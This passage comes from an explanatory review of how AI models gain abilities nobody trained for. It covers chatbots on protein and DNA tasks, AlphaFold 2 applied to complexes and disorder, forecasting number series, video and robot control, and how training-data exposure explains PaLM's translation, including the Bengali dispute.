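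The 12 proteins may not have been new to the models, either. The researchers excluded proteins with similar published structures, but most of the sequences were already public. Fable 5.2 correctly suggested that one plant protein removes a small tag called ubiquitin from other proteins, but a preprint had described this function eight months before the structure was published. The software that passed questions to Claude also added its own text, and the researchers can't rule out that some calls had outside tools attached. When they repeated the catalytic test through a cleaner route, 99 of Fable 5.2's 100 answers about activity stayed the same. They did not repeat the domain and structure tests for Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5.

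Mungall and Joachimiak ran no specialist models on any of these tasks, so their results show only that the chatbots do better than chance. For structure, Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, supplies a comparison with AlphaFold 3. The benchmark gave 12 AI agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic a fixed time to predict the position of every atom in proteins from CASP16, a round of a regular contest in structure prediction. The agents could write and run code but could not use other neural networks. The score, GDT_TS, lays the predicted structure over the real one and averages four percentages:

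GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₄, for example, is the share of residues within 4 ångströms of their true position.

Fable 5.2, the best agent, averaged 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures and 24.1 when it couldn't. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a close structural match to copy, but scored less than half as much as it did when a search found no match. They were barely better than chance at choosing the better of two attempts, even with software that estimates a structure's physical energy. Zheng concludes that people have underestimated coding agents. That may be fair, since few would have expected them to predict protein structures at all, but the drop without databases means that most of the accuracy came from looking things up.

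Ouyang goes further in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, arguing that the models remember proteins instead of working out how they fold. Ouyang tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and checked its written reasoning for signs of memorised proteins. Partial recall would explain why Fable 5.2 found almost every contact in one protein and none in another. But ESM-2, a specialist model, also seems to rely on stored statistics about protein fragments, so a chatbot that does the same differs only in that it has stored less information or uses it less effectively.

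### Ranking mutations

Researchers have more often compared chatbots with specialist models on equal or nearly equal terms when the task is ranking mutations. PG-LLM, a benchmark from a Harvard-led team, uses the 217 laboratory experiments in ProteinGym. A chatbot receives the original protein, a description of the experiment and 50 variants in random order, and must rank the variants from best to worst. It gets no alignment, structure or tools. The team compared 13 chatbots with 95 specialist predictors, which could use whatever inputs they were built for.

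In HyperAI's *The First Standardized Benchmark for Protein Mutation Ranking in LLM*, the best chatbot, Claude Opus 5, had an average rank correlation of 0.406 with the laboratory measurements. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.402, but scored slightly higher than Claude on the experiments that both completed. Among specialist models, ESM-2 with 650 million parameters had 0.411, and the best, VenusREM, which combines a protein's sequence with its structure and information about related proteins, had 0.523.

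Opus 5 beat 41 of the 46 specialist models that use only a sequence, but only 8 of the 49 that also use an alignment or a structure. Chatbots therefore compete well with models given the same information about the protein, although the chatbots also get a written description of the experiment, which ESM-2 can't use.

The chatbots and the sequence-only specialists don't seem to rank mutations in the same way. The specialists' average correlation rose from 0.309 on proteins with few known relatives to 0.411 on proteins with many, while the chatbots' barely changed, from 0.313 to 0.311. A model that has stored the statistics of protein families should do better on proteins with more known relatives. The chatbots may instead be applying general knowledge from text, such as the rule that a charged residue rarely fits inside a protein's water-repelling core. Tu's results support this. GPT-5.5 and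 GPT-6 Astra showed almost no ability to predict the next residue, yet GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same series, could rank mutations about as well as ESM-2.

The format also puts the chatbots at a disadvantage, because they have to keep the whole list of variants in order, while ESM-2 scores each mutation separately. When the number of variants rose from 10 to 100, GPT-5.6 Sol's correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.375, while the scores of ESM-2 and VenusREM barely changed. Letting the chatbots reason for longer improved their rankings, but the gains tailed off well short of the best specialist models.

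The PG-LLM team tested whether chatbots did better when they could identify the publication behind an experiment, and HyperAI reports that the team found no consistent advantage. A later version of the benchmark added 59 experiments from recently published studies. According to Mungall and Joachimiak, the best chatbot still did better than most sequence-only predictors and worse than the leading specialist model.

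### DNA, and a model tuned on English paraphrases

The results for DNA are weaker, and they come from older models. *GenomeQA* (Long, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots from 2025 on 5,200 questions about raw DNA. Half the questions had two possible answers and half had four. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 66% of the two-answer questions right, where guessing gives 50%, and 61% of the four-answer questions, where guessing gives 25%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got 57% and 41%.

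The models did fairly well at distinguishing bacterial, viral, and animal or plant DNA, and at recognising the short patterns that regulatory proteins attach to. They did worse at finding the boundaries between exons and introns, and at predicting chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. Long and colleagues think the models rely on simple local signals, such as short patterns and the proportion of the letters G and C. The instructions had told the models to look for such signals.

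For some of the questions about exon boundaries, the false examples were real sequences rearranged so that each pair of neighbouring letters occurred as often as before. C followed by G is unusually rare in human DNA, so an ordinary shuffle would create too many of these pairs, and a model could spot the fakes by counting them. In the rearranged sequences, counting letters or pairs doesn't help, so the model has to recognise longer patterns. This may be one reason the scores on these questions were low.

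*Emergence of Biological Structural Discovery in General-Purpose Language Models* describes a GPT-2 model fine-tuned only to judge whether two English sentences mean the same thing. Without any training on proteins, it then classified pairs of proteins as related or unrelated with about 84% accuracy. Qwen-3, a far larger model, came close to 100% on the standard tests and had 75% precision on a special set of distantly related proteins.

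The preprint attributes this to a deep structural similarity between human language and proteins. A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuning taught GPT-2 to compare two strings. English paraphrases tend to share words, and related proteins tend to share runs of residues, so a model that learned to measure overlap in English could also measure it in proteins. GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text, a skill that paraphrase training teaches. The lower figure for distant relatives is consistent with this explanation, since they have few residues in common, though the comparison is between precision and accuracy, which are different measures. Biologists have long used alignment programs to find related proteins by overlap, so a fair test of the claim about deep structural similarity would use only pairs that those programs miss.

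GPT-2 was already far above chance, so the ability did not emerge suddenly with Qwen-3, although the preprint describes the improvement between the two models as a phase transition.

### Newer models or different training

These results disagree partly because they come from different generations of models. Opus 4.6 did much worse than the newer Claude models on almost everything that Mungall and Joachimiak tried, and Tu found no real sign of next-residue prediction in Claude models before Opus 4.7. GenomeQA tested only models from 2025, and nobody has reported results for current models on the same questions. Lack of effort doesn't explain Opus 4.6's failures, since at high effort it typically used about 20,000 tokens of reasoning on each catalytic question, compared with 2,500 for Fable 5.2. More effort even made it worse in one respect, raising the number of shuffled proteins to which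 it assigned domains from 5 of 60 in an earlier run, apparently at low effort, to 28. Still, this evidence comes from one older model, and the researchers used different settings and routes for different models.

GPT-6.2 Astra is as recent as Fable 5.2, but its gap on Tu's test was 1.1 points, compared with 45.1 for Fable 5.2, so age can't explain the differences between developers. For the ability Tu tested, training data seems to matter more than how advanced a model is.

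Performance also depends on the task. Neon showed no ability to predict the next residue, but it detected all 20 aspartate mutants and found real contacts far more often than chance. Either these abilities are largely separate, or the low effort setting masked what Neon had learned about sequences. Mungall and Joachimiak can't tell which, because Neon used reasoning on every next-residue question while Opus 5.5 at low effort used none.

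Newer models are still worse than specialists at predicting structures from sequence alone. Fable 5.2, among the strongest models available, scored 24.1 without databases.

### Whether the developers specified these abilities

Tu's title states that Claude "was trained on protein sequences at scale". Anthropic has not disclosed its training data, so the evidence is the model's behaviour. That is good evidence that the data contained protein sequences, but weaker evidence that Anthropic meant to include them. Web pages and public databases hold billions of residues, and a developer could collect some unintentionally, as OpenAI collected French for GPT-2. However, other developers draw on much the same public web, and their models show almost no ability on Tu's test. This suggests that Anthropic deliberately added protein sequences, or at least chose not to filter them out.

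If Anthropic deliberately added protein sequences to the training data, next-residue prediction is not an unspecified ability, because it is next-token prediction on protein data. Naming a domain or noticing a missing catalytic residue could still be unspecified, as contact prediction is for ESM-2. But if Anthropic also rewarded the model for annotating proteins during reinforcement learning, those abilities were goals too. The published tests cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and Mungall and Joachimiak draw no conclusion about how the models were trained.

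The companies are interested in the subject. According to HyperAI, Anthropic has reported Claude's scores on ProteinGym-Hard, a protein benchmark. A company can measure an ability without training for it, but it has an obvious reason to improve a score that it tracks from one model to the next. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) also refers to earlier work in which Claude designed new proteins. Claude did this by running other people's specialist models, so that work shows skill with tools rather than an ability to read sequences.

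OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes proteins that the models designed using reasoning and ordinary code. "Intrinsic" here means that the designing model did not call on a specialist biology model, and does not rule out that OpenAI trained for the task. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, adds that the team used specialist structure predictors to narrow down the candidates. OpenAI's models improved quickly at ranking mutations by their effect on stability, from a score of 0.41 for GPT-5.6 to 0.57 for GPT-6.2, but remained weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence. OpenAI acknowledges that memorisation may have raised some benchmark scores.

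The GPT-2 experiment is a clearer example of an unspecified ability than any of the results from commercial chatbots, because the model was fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases among English sentences. Its accuracy on proteins is also the easiest to explain without assuming that the model knows any biology.

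## Putting a new task into a form the model already handles

GPT-2 summarised an article when researchers added "TL;DR:" at the end. People have used the same approach with models of proteins, video and much else. They take a problem the model never trained on, write it so that it resembles the model's usual input, run the model unchanged and translate the output back into an answer:

answer = d(f(e(problem))).

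Here f is the trained model, e turns the problem into an input, and d interprets the output. Users only have to invent e and d, which may take a few lines of code. One example is giving a chatbot a protein as a string of letters. AlphaFold 2 is a more informative example, because DeepMind published what it trained the system to do and other researchers have tested other uses extensively.

### Two protein chains presented as one

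Many proteins work only when attached to others, in groups called complexes. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on individual chains, and the system takes one sequence and an alignment of its relatives as input. *Protein–protein interaction prediction methods* describes how users applied it to complexes anyway. The developers of RoseTTAFold, an early attempt to replicate AlphaFold 2, had joined two sequences into one with a gap between them, and users of AlphaFold 2 did something similar. Some connected the chains with a string of glycine, the smallest amino acid, as a flexible linker. Others only changed the residue numbering. If the first chain ends at residue 150 and the second starts at 351, for example, the network processes the second chain as a distant part of the same protein.

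There were good reasons to expect this to work. Long chains often fold into several domains that touch each other, and according to *AF2Complex predicts direct physical interactions in multimeric proteins with deep learning*, these contacts are physically no different from contacts between separate chains. AlphaFold 2 had therefore trained on this kind of contact, though never between two chains. The change users made also occurs in evolution, since many proteins that form complexes in bacteria are fused into one long chain in more complex organisms.

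The alignment can help too. If researchers put each species' versions of the two proteins in the same row, columns in one chain may vary together with columns in the other. Biologists were already using such patterns to predict contacts between proteins, so the review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* calls AlphaFold 2's success with complexes "not unexpected".

Bryant, Pozzati and Elofsson (2022), in *Improved prediction of protein-protein interactions using AlphaFold2*, tested the system on pairs of different proteins, using carefully prepared alignments. It produced an acceptable model for 63% of the pairs. "Acceptable" means a DockQ score of at least 0.23, where

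DockQ = [F + 1/(1 + (I/1.5)²) + 1/(1 + (L/8.5)²)] / 3.

F is the share of real contacts between the chains that the model reproduces. I is the typical error at the interface in ångströms, and L is the error in the position of the smaller chain once the larger one is lined up. A model with 30% of the contacts, an interface error of 4 ångströms and a position error of 10 ångströms would score 0.28. It would show roughly where the two proteins meet but get most of the detail wrong.

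The team also used the predicted interfaces to judge whether two proteins interact. They could find 51% of the interacting pairs while wrongly accepting 1% of the others. Most pairs of proteins don't interact, so even a 1% error rate can produce more false pairs than real ones. In a search through 100,000 pairs of which 100 interact, the method would find 51 real pairs and about 1,000 false ones.

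*A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications* describes another test, which was to predict how many copies of a protein join together. Researchers modelled 87 proteins both singly and in groups, and checked which version scored best. That version had the right number of copies for 71 of the proteins, including 28 of the 30 that stay single and 29 of the 35 that form pairs, but only 7 of the 13 that form groups of four.

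Docking programs, the older tools for this task, search for the arrangement in which two proteins fit together best. *From complete cross-docking to partners identification and binding sites predictions* reports that AlphaFold 2 and a version of it retrained on complexes both outperform them. Both versions have trouble with small interfaces, some complexes from plants and animals, and antibodies attached to their targets. Antibodies are difficult because an antibody and its target have usually not evolved together over millions of years, so the sequence alignment holds little information about how they fit.

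DeepMind retrained AlphaFold to predict protein complexes, producing AlphaFold-Multimer. In independent tests, the original and retrained systems have predicted the right interface in 50% to 70% of cases, which means much of the ability was present before anyone trained for it. AlphaFold 3 and similar systems now also predict how proteins attach to DNA, RNA and small molecules.

### Reading disorder from the confidence score

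AlphaFold 2 gives each residue a confidence score, and users found another use for it without changing the input at all. The score is the network's estimate of its own lDDT, a measure of accuracy that *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains. It takes pairs of atoms that lie within 15 ångströms of each other in the real structure and checks how closely the model preserves the distance between them:

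lDDT = 100 × (F₀.₅ + F₁ + F₂ + F₄) / 4,

where F₂, for example, is the share of distances that are right to within 2 ångströms.

Some stretches of protein are disordered, meaning they have no fixed shape. One study estimated that they contain between 37% and 50% of the residues in human proteins. No single structure can be right for them, so a network that has learned to estimate its own accuracy should give them low confidence scores. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, DeepMind tested AlphaFold 2's confidence score as a detector of disorder and measured an AUROC of 0.897, competitive with the best specialist program of the time. DeepMind had also trained a separate output of AlphaFold 2 to predict whether a residue would be visible in an experimental structure. That output reached 0.921, so training for a closely related task gave better results than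 reusing the confidence score.

A low confidence score can have causes other than disorder, such as an alignment with few related sequences. *Real-time structure search and structure classification for AlphaFold protein models* examined AlphaFold's predictions across many species. Two specialist programs classed 14% to 18% of residues as disordered, while 25% had confidence scores below 50 and 36.5% had scores below 70.

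AlphaFold 2 gives confident scores to some disordered regions, which have no fixed shape on their own. *Systematic identification of conditionally folded intrinsically disordered regions by AlphaFold2* examined about 3.5 million human residues that a specialist program classed as disordered, and found that 14.3% of them had confident scores. Some disordered regions fold when they attach to another molecule, and AlphaFold 2 may show that folded shape with high confidence.

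### Proteins that change their fold

A few proteins switch between two folds. One end of the bacterial protein RfaH is a pair of helices until the protein attaches to the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and then that end refolds into strands. These proteins are a good test of what AlphaFold has learned. A system that had learned the physics of folding should be able to find both shapes, while one that had learned typical shapes for each protein family would tend to find only the familiar one.

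The results favour the second description. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a review, finds that deep learning models tend to predict only a protein's dominant shape. For *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues generated more than 280,000 structures with several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. The models succeeded for only 35% of fold-switching proteins that were probably in the training data, and the researchers attribute some of those successes to memorised structures.

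Memorisation is hard to prove in a finished network because nobody can remove a structure from its training data and try again. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, instead used a network with the same architecture as AlphaFold 2 but trained on fewer structures. This let them test alternative protein shapes that AlphaFold 2 had seen in training and the other network had not. They concluded that some of AlphaFold 2's successes came from its training set.

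Familiar structures can also lead a model to wrong predictions. The human protein BCCIP comes in two versions that share much of their sequence but fold completely differently. AlphaFold's training data included one of these folds, and *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* cites the other as one that AlphaFold 2 and 3 get wrong. *Fold-switching proteins* reports that predictors miss alternative folds even when the alignment clearly contains the evidence for them, so a shortage of information doesn't explain all such errors.

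The results on complexes still hold, because researchers checked them against experimental structures. But the evidence suggests that joining two chains works best where the interface resembles contacts AlphaFold 2 has already learned, and that the model can't be relied on to calculate an unfamiliar interface from physical forces.

### Number series written as text

A language model can forecast electricity use or sales if someone writes the past values as a string of digits and lets the model continue it. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues did this with GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-2 in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023). The forecasts were about as good as those of purpose-built models trained on the series being forecast, and sometimes better.

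The model's probabilities for digits also show how uncertain a forecast is. Suppose the model gives the digit 4 a probability of 0.5 after "0.", and the digit 2 a probability of 0.2 after "0.4". The next value then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of lying between 0.42 and 0.43. Repeating this for other digits gives a full distribution, which may have several peaks. This is useful for forecasting quantities such as the sales of a shop that will be either open or closed.

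Gruver and colleagues attribute the result partly to this flexibility and partly to language models' bias toward simple and repeated patterns. Many series repeat by day, week or season. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, would be well suited to such series, but Gruver and colleagues did not look for these circuits.

How the numbers are written matters a great deal. Larger models were generally better, but GPT-4 sometimes did worse than GPT-3 because its tokenizer splits numbers into less suitable pieces. Its probabilities were also less reliable, which the team thinks is a side effect of training on human feedback. Others have since tried the method on newer models. *In-Context and Few-Shots Learning for Forecasting Time Series Data* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which each value had 15 decimal places, so most of the input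 digits carried almost no useful information.

Specialised forecasting models have also changed. In 2023 several groups trained large forecasting models from scratch on big collections of time series, a development that *LSTPrompt* (2024) reviews. Like text models, these need no training on the user's own series, so text models lose their main advantage. The purpose-built models in the 2023 comparison were an easier standard to meet. *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025) cautions that prompted text models may also fall short of text models fine-tuned on time series, especially for specialised data. Unlike a pure forecaster, a text model can still take written information into account, such as a note that a factory will close next week.

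### A frozen text model with new inputs and outputs

Researchers can train e and d instead of writing them by hand. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) froze GPT-2's attention layers and most of its other parameters, then trained a new input layer, which turned images, bits or amino acids into the kind of numbers GPT-2 processes, and a new output layer, which produced the answer. The training also adjusted the parameters that encode position and those that rescale the numbers between layers.

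The frozen model did about as well at numerical computation, image classification and recognising protein folds as transformers the team trained entirely on those tasks. The team suggests that the attention layers had learned operations useful for many kinds of data.

This is weaker evidence of an unspecified ability than the other cases provide. The new layers were trained to do each task, so GPT-2 contributed reusable operations rather than the ability itself. The comparison models had to learn everything from the data for one task, and the performance of such models depends heavily on settings such as the size of each training step. GPT-2 could therefore match them without matching the best specialized models for images or proteins.

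### Video models asked to do vision tasks

Google's Veo 3 generates short videos from a written instruction and can start from a supplied image. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) describes using it as a general vision system. For example, to divide a picture into separate objects, a user can request a video in which each object turns a different colour. To solve a maze, the user supplies a picture of it and requests a video of something moving from the entrance to the exit. The model returns an eight-second video, and the user reads the answer from its frames.

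The researchers compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, released a few months earlier, to show how fast the ability was improving. They treated the whole service as one system, including a component that rewrites the user's instruction before the video generator receives it. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which component was responsible for it.

A typical weakness of video models is that they can alter a maze while solving it. If a wall moves or disappears during the video, a path through it doesn't solve the original maze. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) therefore scores how faithfully a video preserves the maze separately from how well the movement follows the rules. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored above 95 for preserving the puzzle in all five types tested, while the fast version of Veo 3.1 scored 43.2 on ordinary mazes and 22.5 on mazes with traps. On mazes with traps, the larger Veo 3.1 scored 82.2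 for preserving the maze but only 1.5 for following the rules, compared with Sora 2's 3.9.

Training rewards a video model for producing plausible videos. A small change in the background does no harm in most videos, but in a maze it can make the answer wrong. The team also fine-tuned an open model, Wan2.2, on their puzzles, which made maze-solving a specified task for that model.

### Language models steering robots

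A language model can direct a robot by writing numbers, which robots take as commands. A user sends the model camera images, the robot's current position and an instruction. The model writes where the robot's hand should go next, and ordinary software works out how to bend the joints to get it there. Then the cycle repeats with new images.

Language models had a smaller role in robotics at first. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a chore into steps, while other software controlled the movements (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). In 2023, Google fine-tuned a model on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it produced movements directly. Such vision-language-action models are now the specialized models in the field.

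In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and within days users had it painting pictures with a robot arm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, compared it with 40 specialist systems on 42 simulated tasks. These are its success rates and those of DM0.5, the best specialist overall:

| Type of task (% completed) | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0 | 2.1 |
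| Generalization | 30.5 | 11.0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 |

Astra succeeded in 40% of attempts at a task that involves solving an equation, while no specialist reached 5%. It built a tower of blocks in 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best specialist, and in one attempt it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. Unlike the specialists, Astra had the advantage of a written description of each task and how the benchmark scored it. But GPT-5.5 received the same information in the same format and completed only 0.9% of its attempts, so the format alone can't explain Astra's result.

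More time and more examples help a great deal in simulation. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 81.9% on the same benchmark when Astra could study the training demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Astra wrote notes and reusable programs from the demonstrations, and used the extra steps to notice failed movements and try again. The benefit shrank as tasks became less like the demonstrations. A single demonstration had not helped in Zhang and colleagues' tests, perhaps because it gave Astra much less information than a whole training set.

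Real robots allow fewer second attempts, because some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone. *VICTR* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Astra controlled two robot arms. The study found that Astra was a capable planner, but that systems built for robots were still better at carrying out the movements. Cost is another obstacle. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the top language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115.

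The newest test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), uses a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, each language model practised five times, kept only the notes and programs it had written, and then made ten attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

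Success rates differed sharply between tasks, which the average doesn't show. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The test didn't include any specialist robot systems, so it doesn't show whether language models are the best choice.

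It is also uncertain whether the latest models' robot skills are still unspecified. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) described their chatbots in July as having no robotics training, but Playground suspects that developers have since fine-tuned models for robots. A model controls a robot largely by writing code, and across 21 language models Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding ability and robot control. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the trend for earlier models, which on Playground's scale means about nine times the odds of beating a rival. This gap suggests fine-tuning, but better vision or spatial reasoning could have the same effect. OpenAI had a robotics team until November, when it moved those researchers to other teams, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*.

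### What predicts failure

The robot experiments give the clearest evidence that the choice of e and d matters, because researchers changed the format but kept the model the same. Astra did worse when it specified joint angles than when it specified the hand's position. Berman and colleagues found that a model's score depended as much on the robot and the method of control as on the model. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but some could guide a four-legged robot through simple surroundings when a separate trained controller handled its gait. A position in space has an obvious connection to an image and to phrases such as "left of the cup", while a list of joint angles has hardly any. GPT-4's trouble with divided numbers is a milder case of the same problem.

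Some answers also don't fit the model's output, however the user changes the input. AlphaFold 2 returns one structure at a time, which suits a stable complex but not a protein that alternates between two folds. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands per second, while the language models they tested could produce fewer than one. Even when the researchers paused the simulation to give the models time for each command, the models could not make the humanoid stand up.

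Failures are hardest to anticipate when the format is familiar but the pattern behind it isn't. An antibody and its target look like any other pair of chains, and a shirt on a chair looks like any other object to pick up. The model then produces an answer in the usual form, and its own checks may not reveal the error. AlphaFold 2 can assign high confidence to a region that has no fixed shape, and Astra often can't detect whether a movement has achieved its purpose. Users therefore need a separate test of the answer, such as an experimental structure, the next value in the series or a sensor in the dishwasher rack.

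## When training data or a shortcut explains the ability

A model can produce the right answer in a less impressive way than people assume. A language model may translate well because its training data contained translations (training exposure). A medical network may detect a disease from traces that the hospital's equipment leaves in an image, which researchers call a shortcut. Researchers need the training data to test for exposure, and they usually need images from other hospitals to test for such a shortcut.

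### Foreign text in "English" data

GPT-2's developers tried to remove non-English pages but left 10 megabytes of French in the training data. Blevins and Zettlemoyer found in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022) that such leftovers are normal. They ran a language classifier over six collections of supposedly English text and estimated that each held between 300,000 and 406 million tokens in other languages. The makers of one collection, C4, had used a classifier to exclude non-English text.

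The pair then tested English models on more than 50 languages. One task was to label each word's part of speech, using a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers while the model itself stayed unchanged. For the larger version of RoBERTa, a model from Facebook, accuracy in a language had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the amount of that language in the training data. Similarity to English mattered less. For Google's T5, the correlation with the amount of training data was only 0.13, probably because T5 replaces many characters from other scripts with a placeholder.

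A correlation doesn't prove that the foreign text caused the ability. Blevins and Zettlemoyer suggested retraining the models on purely English text to find out, but doubted that anyone could produce enough of it.

### Counting the translations in PaLM's data

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) came close to that experiment. They studied PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google language model that could translate although nobody had deliberately given it translations. They divided its training text into passages of up to 2,048 tokens, each from a single document, and used a program to label each token's language. About 1.4% of the passages contained both English and one of 44 other languages.

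Most of these passages were not translations. Of 100 English-French passages that the researchers read, about 20 contained translated text and another 20 had a looser connection, such as an English discussion of a French quotation. In many of the rest, unrelated French and English text appeared on the same web page.

To count translations automatically, they used a second program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, whatever the language. They paired each sentence in the passage's less common language with the closest sentence in the other, and kept the pair if

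1 − (u·v) / (|u||v|) < 0.6,

where u and v are the two lists. The result is 0 for lists that point in the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones. Further filters removed pairs with very different lengths, among others. The researchers report more than 30 million pairs, although their counts for the 44 languages add up to about 28 million. These are some of the counts:

| Language | Passages in that language alone | Sentence pairs with English |
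|---|---|---|
| French | 110 million | 6.6 million |
| Russian | 18 million | 2.1 million |
| Hindi | 1.4 million | 121,092 |
| Bengali | 826,933 | 43,046 |
| Gujarati | 146,990 | 5,333 |

Most of the pairs were good, at least for French. An ordinary translation system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 on BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection. The search missed translated words and phrases, as well as translations between two non-English languages, so the true exposure to translations was probably higher.

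The searches also showed that writers on the web often label a translation with the language's own name, such as "Français:", whereas researchers had been prompting PaLM with "French:". When Briakou and colleagues switched to the native names, PaLM's zero-shot translations out of English improved from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, a 100-point scale for overlap in short runs of characters. The score rose mostly because PaLM wrote in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%. With five worked examples in the input, the label made no difference. Earlier zero-shot tests had therefore underestimated what PaLM could do.

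### Training without the translations

Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on text with and without the translations. Passages with translations made up only 0.5% of the text, and the researchers replaced them with other bilingual passages. In further runs they removed all bilingual text, and then everything that wasn't English. These are the zero-shot BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English:

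| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Accidental translations in the training data explain much of the smaller model's ability but little of the larger one's. Without them, the smaller model lost 59% of its score and the larger one lost 8%. With five examples in the input, the losses were 40% and 10%.

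The score of 17.3 is surprisingly high for a model meant to be trained only on English, but the language filter makes mistakes, so some French and German certainly remained in the training data. The larger model may have made better use of this text, or of the many words that English shares with neighbouring languages. It could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, which fits both explanations.

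The full PaLM is almost 70 times the size of the larger test model. If the trend continues, PaLM depended on translations even less, but the team did not retrain a model of that size. Both test models also trained on the same amount of text, which was probably too little for the larger one.

### Google, CBS and Bengali

PaLM's ability in Bengali had caused a public argument before Briakou and colleagues published these counts. The argument began at Google's developer conference in May 2022, where chief executive Sundar Pichai showed the model two Bengali questions with answers in Bengali and English, then asked it new questions in Bengali. PaLM correctly named the national song of Bangladesh and listed popular pizza toppings in New York. Pichai (2022) told the audience that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English" and that nobody had explicitly taught it to translate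 or answer questions.

In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on Google. In the CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the narrator said that a Google program had adapted by itself after receiving prompts in Bengali, although Google had not trained it to know that language. James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, then said that with very little prompting in Bengali, "it can now translate all of Bengali". Pichai then described AI as a "black box" that nobody fully understands, but he did not repeat his claim about parallel sentences.

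Many viewers thought the program was Google's chatbot Bard, which appeared in the same broadcast. A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that it was PaLM, the model underlying Bard.

Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM lists Bengali as 0.026% of the training data, BuzzFeed News reported. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so that share is about 200 million tokens of Bengali. Mitchell added that no AI can produce well-formed sentences in a language it has never had access to. The linguist Emily Bender objected to Manyika's phrase "all of Bengali", asking what it meant and how anyone had tested it.

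Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesperson, Jason Post, said the company had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate between them or answer questions, which he said it had learned to do "on its own".

The narrator's statement was false, and Mitchell was right about the data. Counts published in May 2023 by Briakou and colleagues, two of them at Google, also contradicted Pichai's claim from 2022. Some of the 43,046 Bengali-English pairs are surely mismatches, but nearly all of them would have to be for PaLM never to have seen a translation.

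Post's defence is mostly sound. PaLM's developers did not set translation as a goal, so it counts as an unspecified ability. But "on its own" leaves out the thousands of times that training rewarded PaLM for predicting the next word of a translation. Manyika exaggerated a real ability. With five examples in the input, PaLM averaged 35.4 BLEU when translating into English from 29 less common languages, including Bengali, and 40.6 from the four European ones. Those scores are good, but they fall short of translating "all" of a language.

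### How much exposure is too much

The presence of Bengali in the training data doesn't settle whether the result was impressive, since nobody in this argument thinks a model can learn a language from nothing. PaLM's data had 43,046 Bengali translation pairs, about a thousandth of the 40.8 million in the standard French-English collection. If a model translates well after so few examples, it must have combined them with other things it learned, such as Bengali from ordinary Bengali text and the general idea of translation from other languages, and generalising from sparse data in this way is also an ability.

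Blevins and Zettlemoyer take a similar view. They note that the models generalise to other languages much better than expected. They don't consider foreign text in English data a flaw, and object only to calling the result zero-shot. A model can even learn to translate a language without direct translations. In the speech that introduced PaLM's ability in Bengali, Pichai also announced 24 new languages for Google Translate that a model had learned this way.

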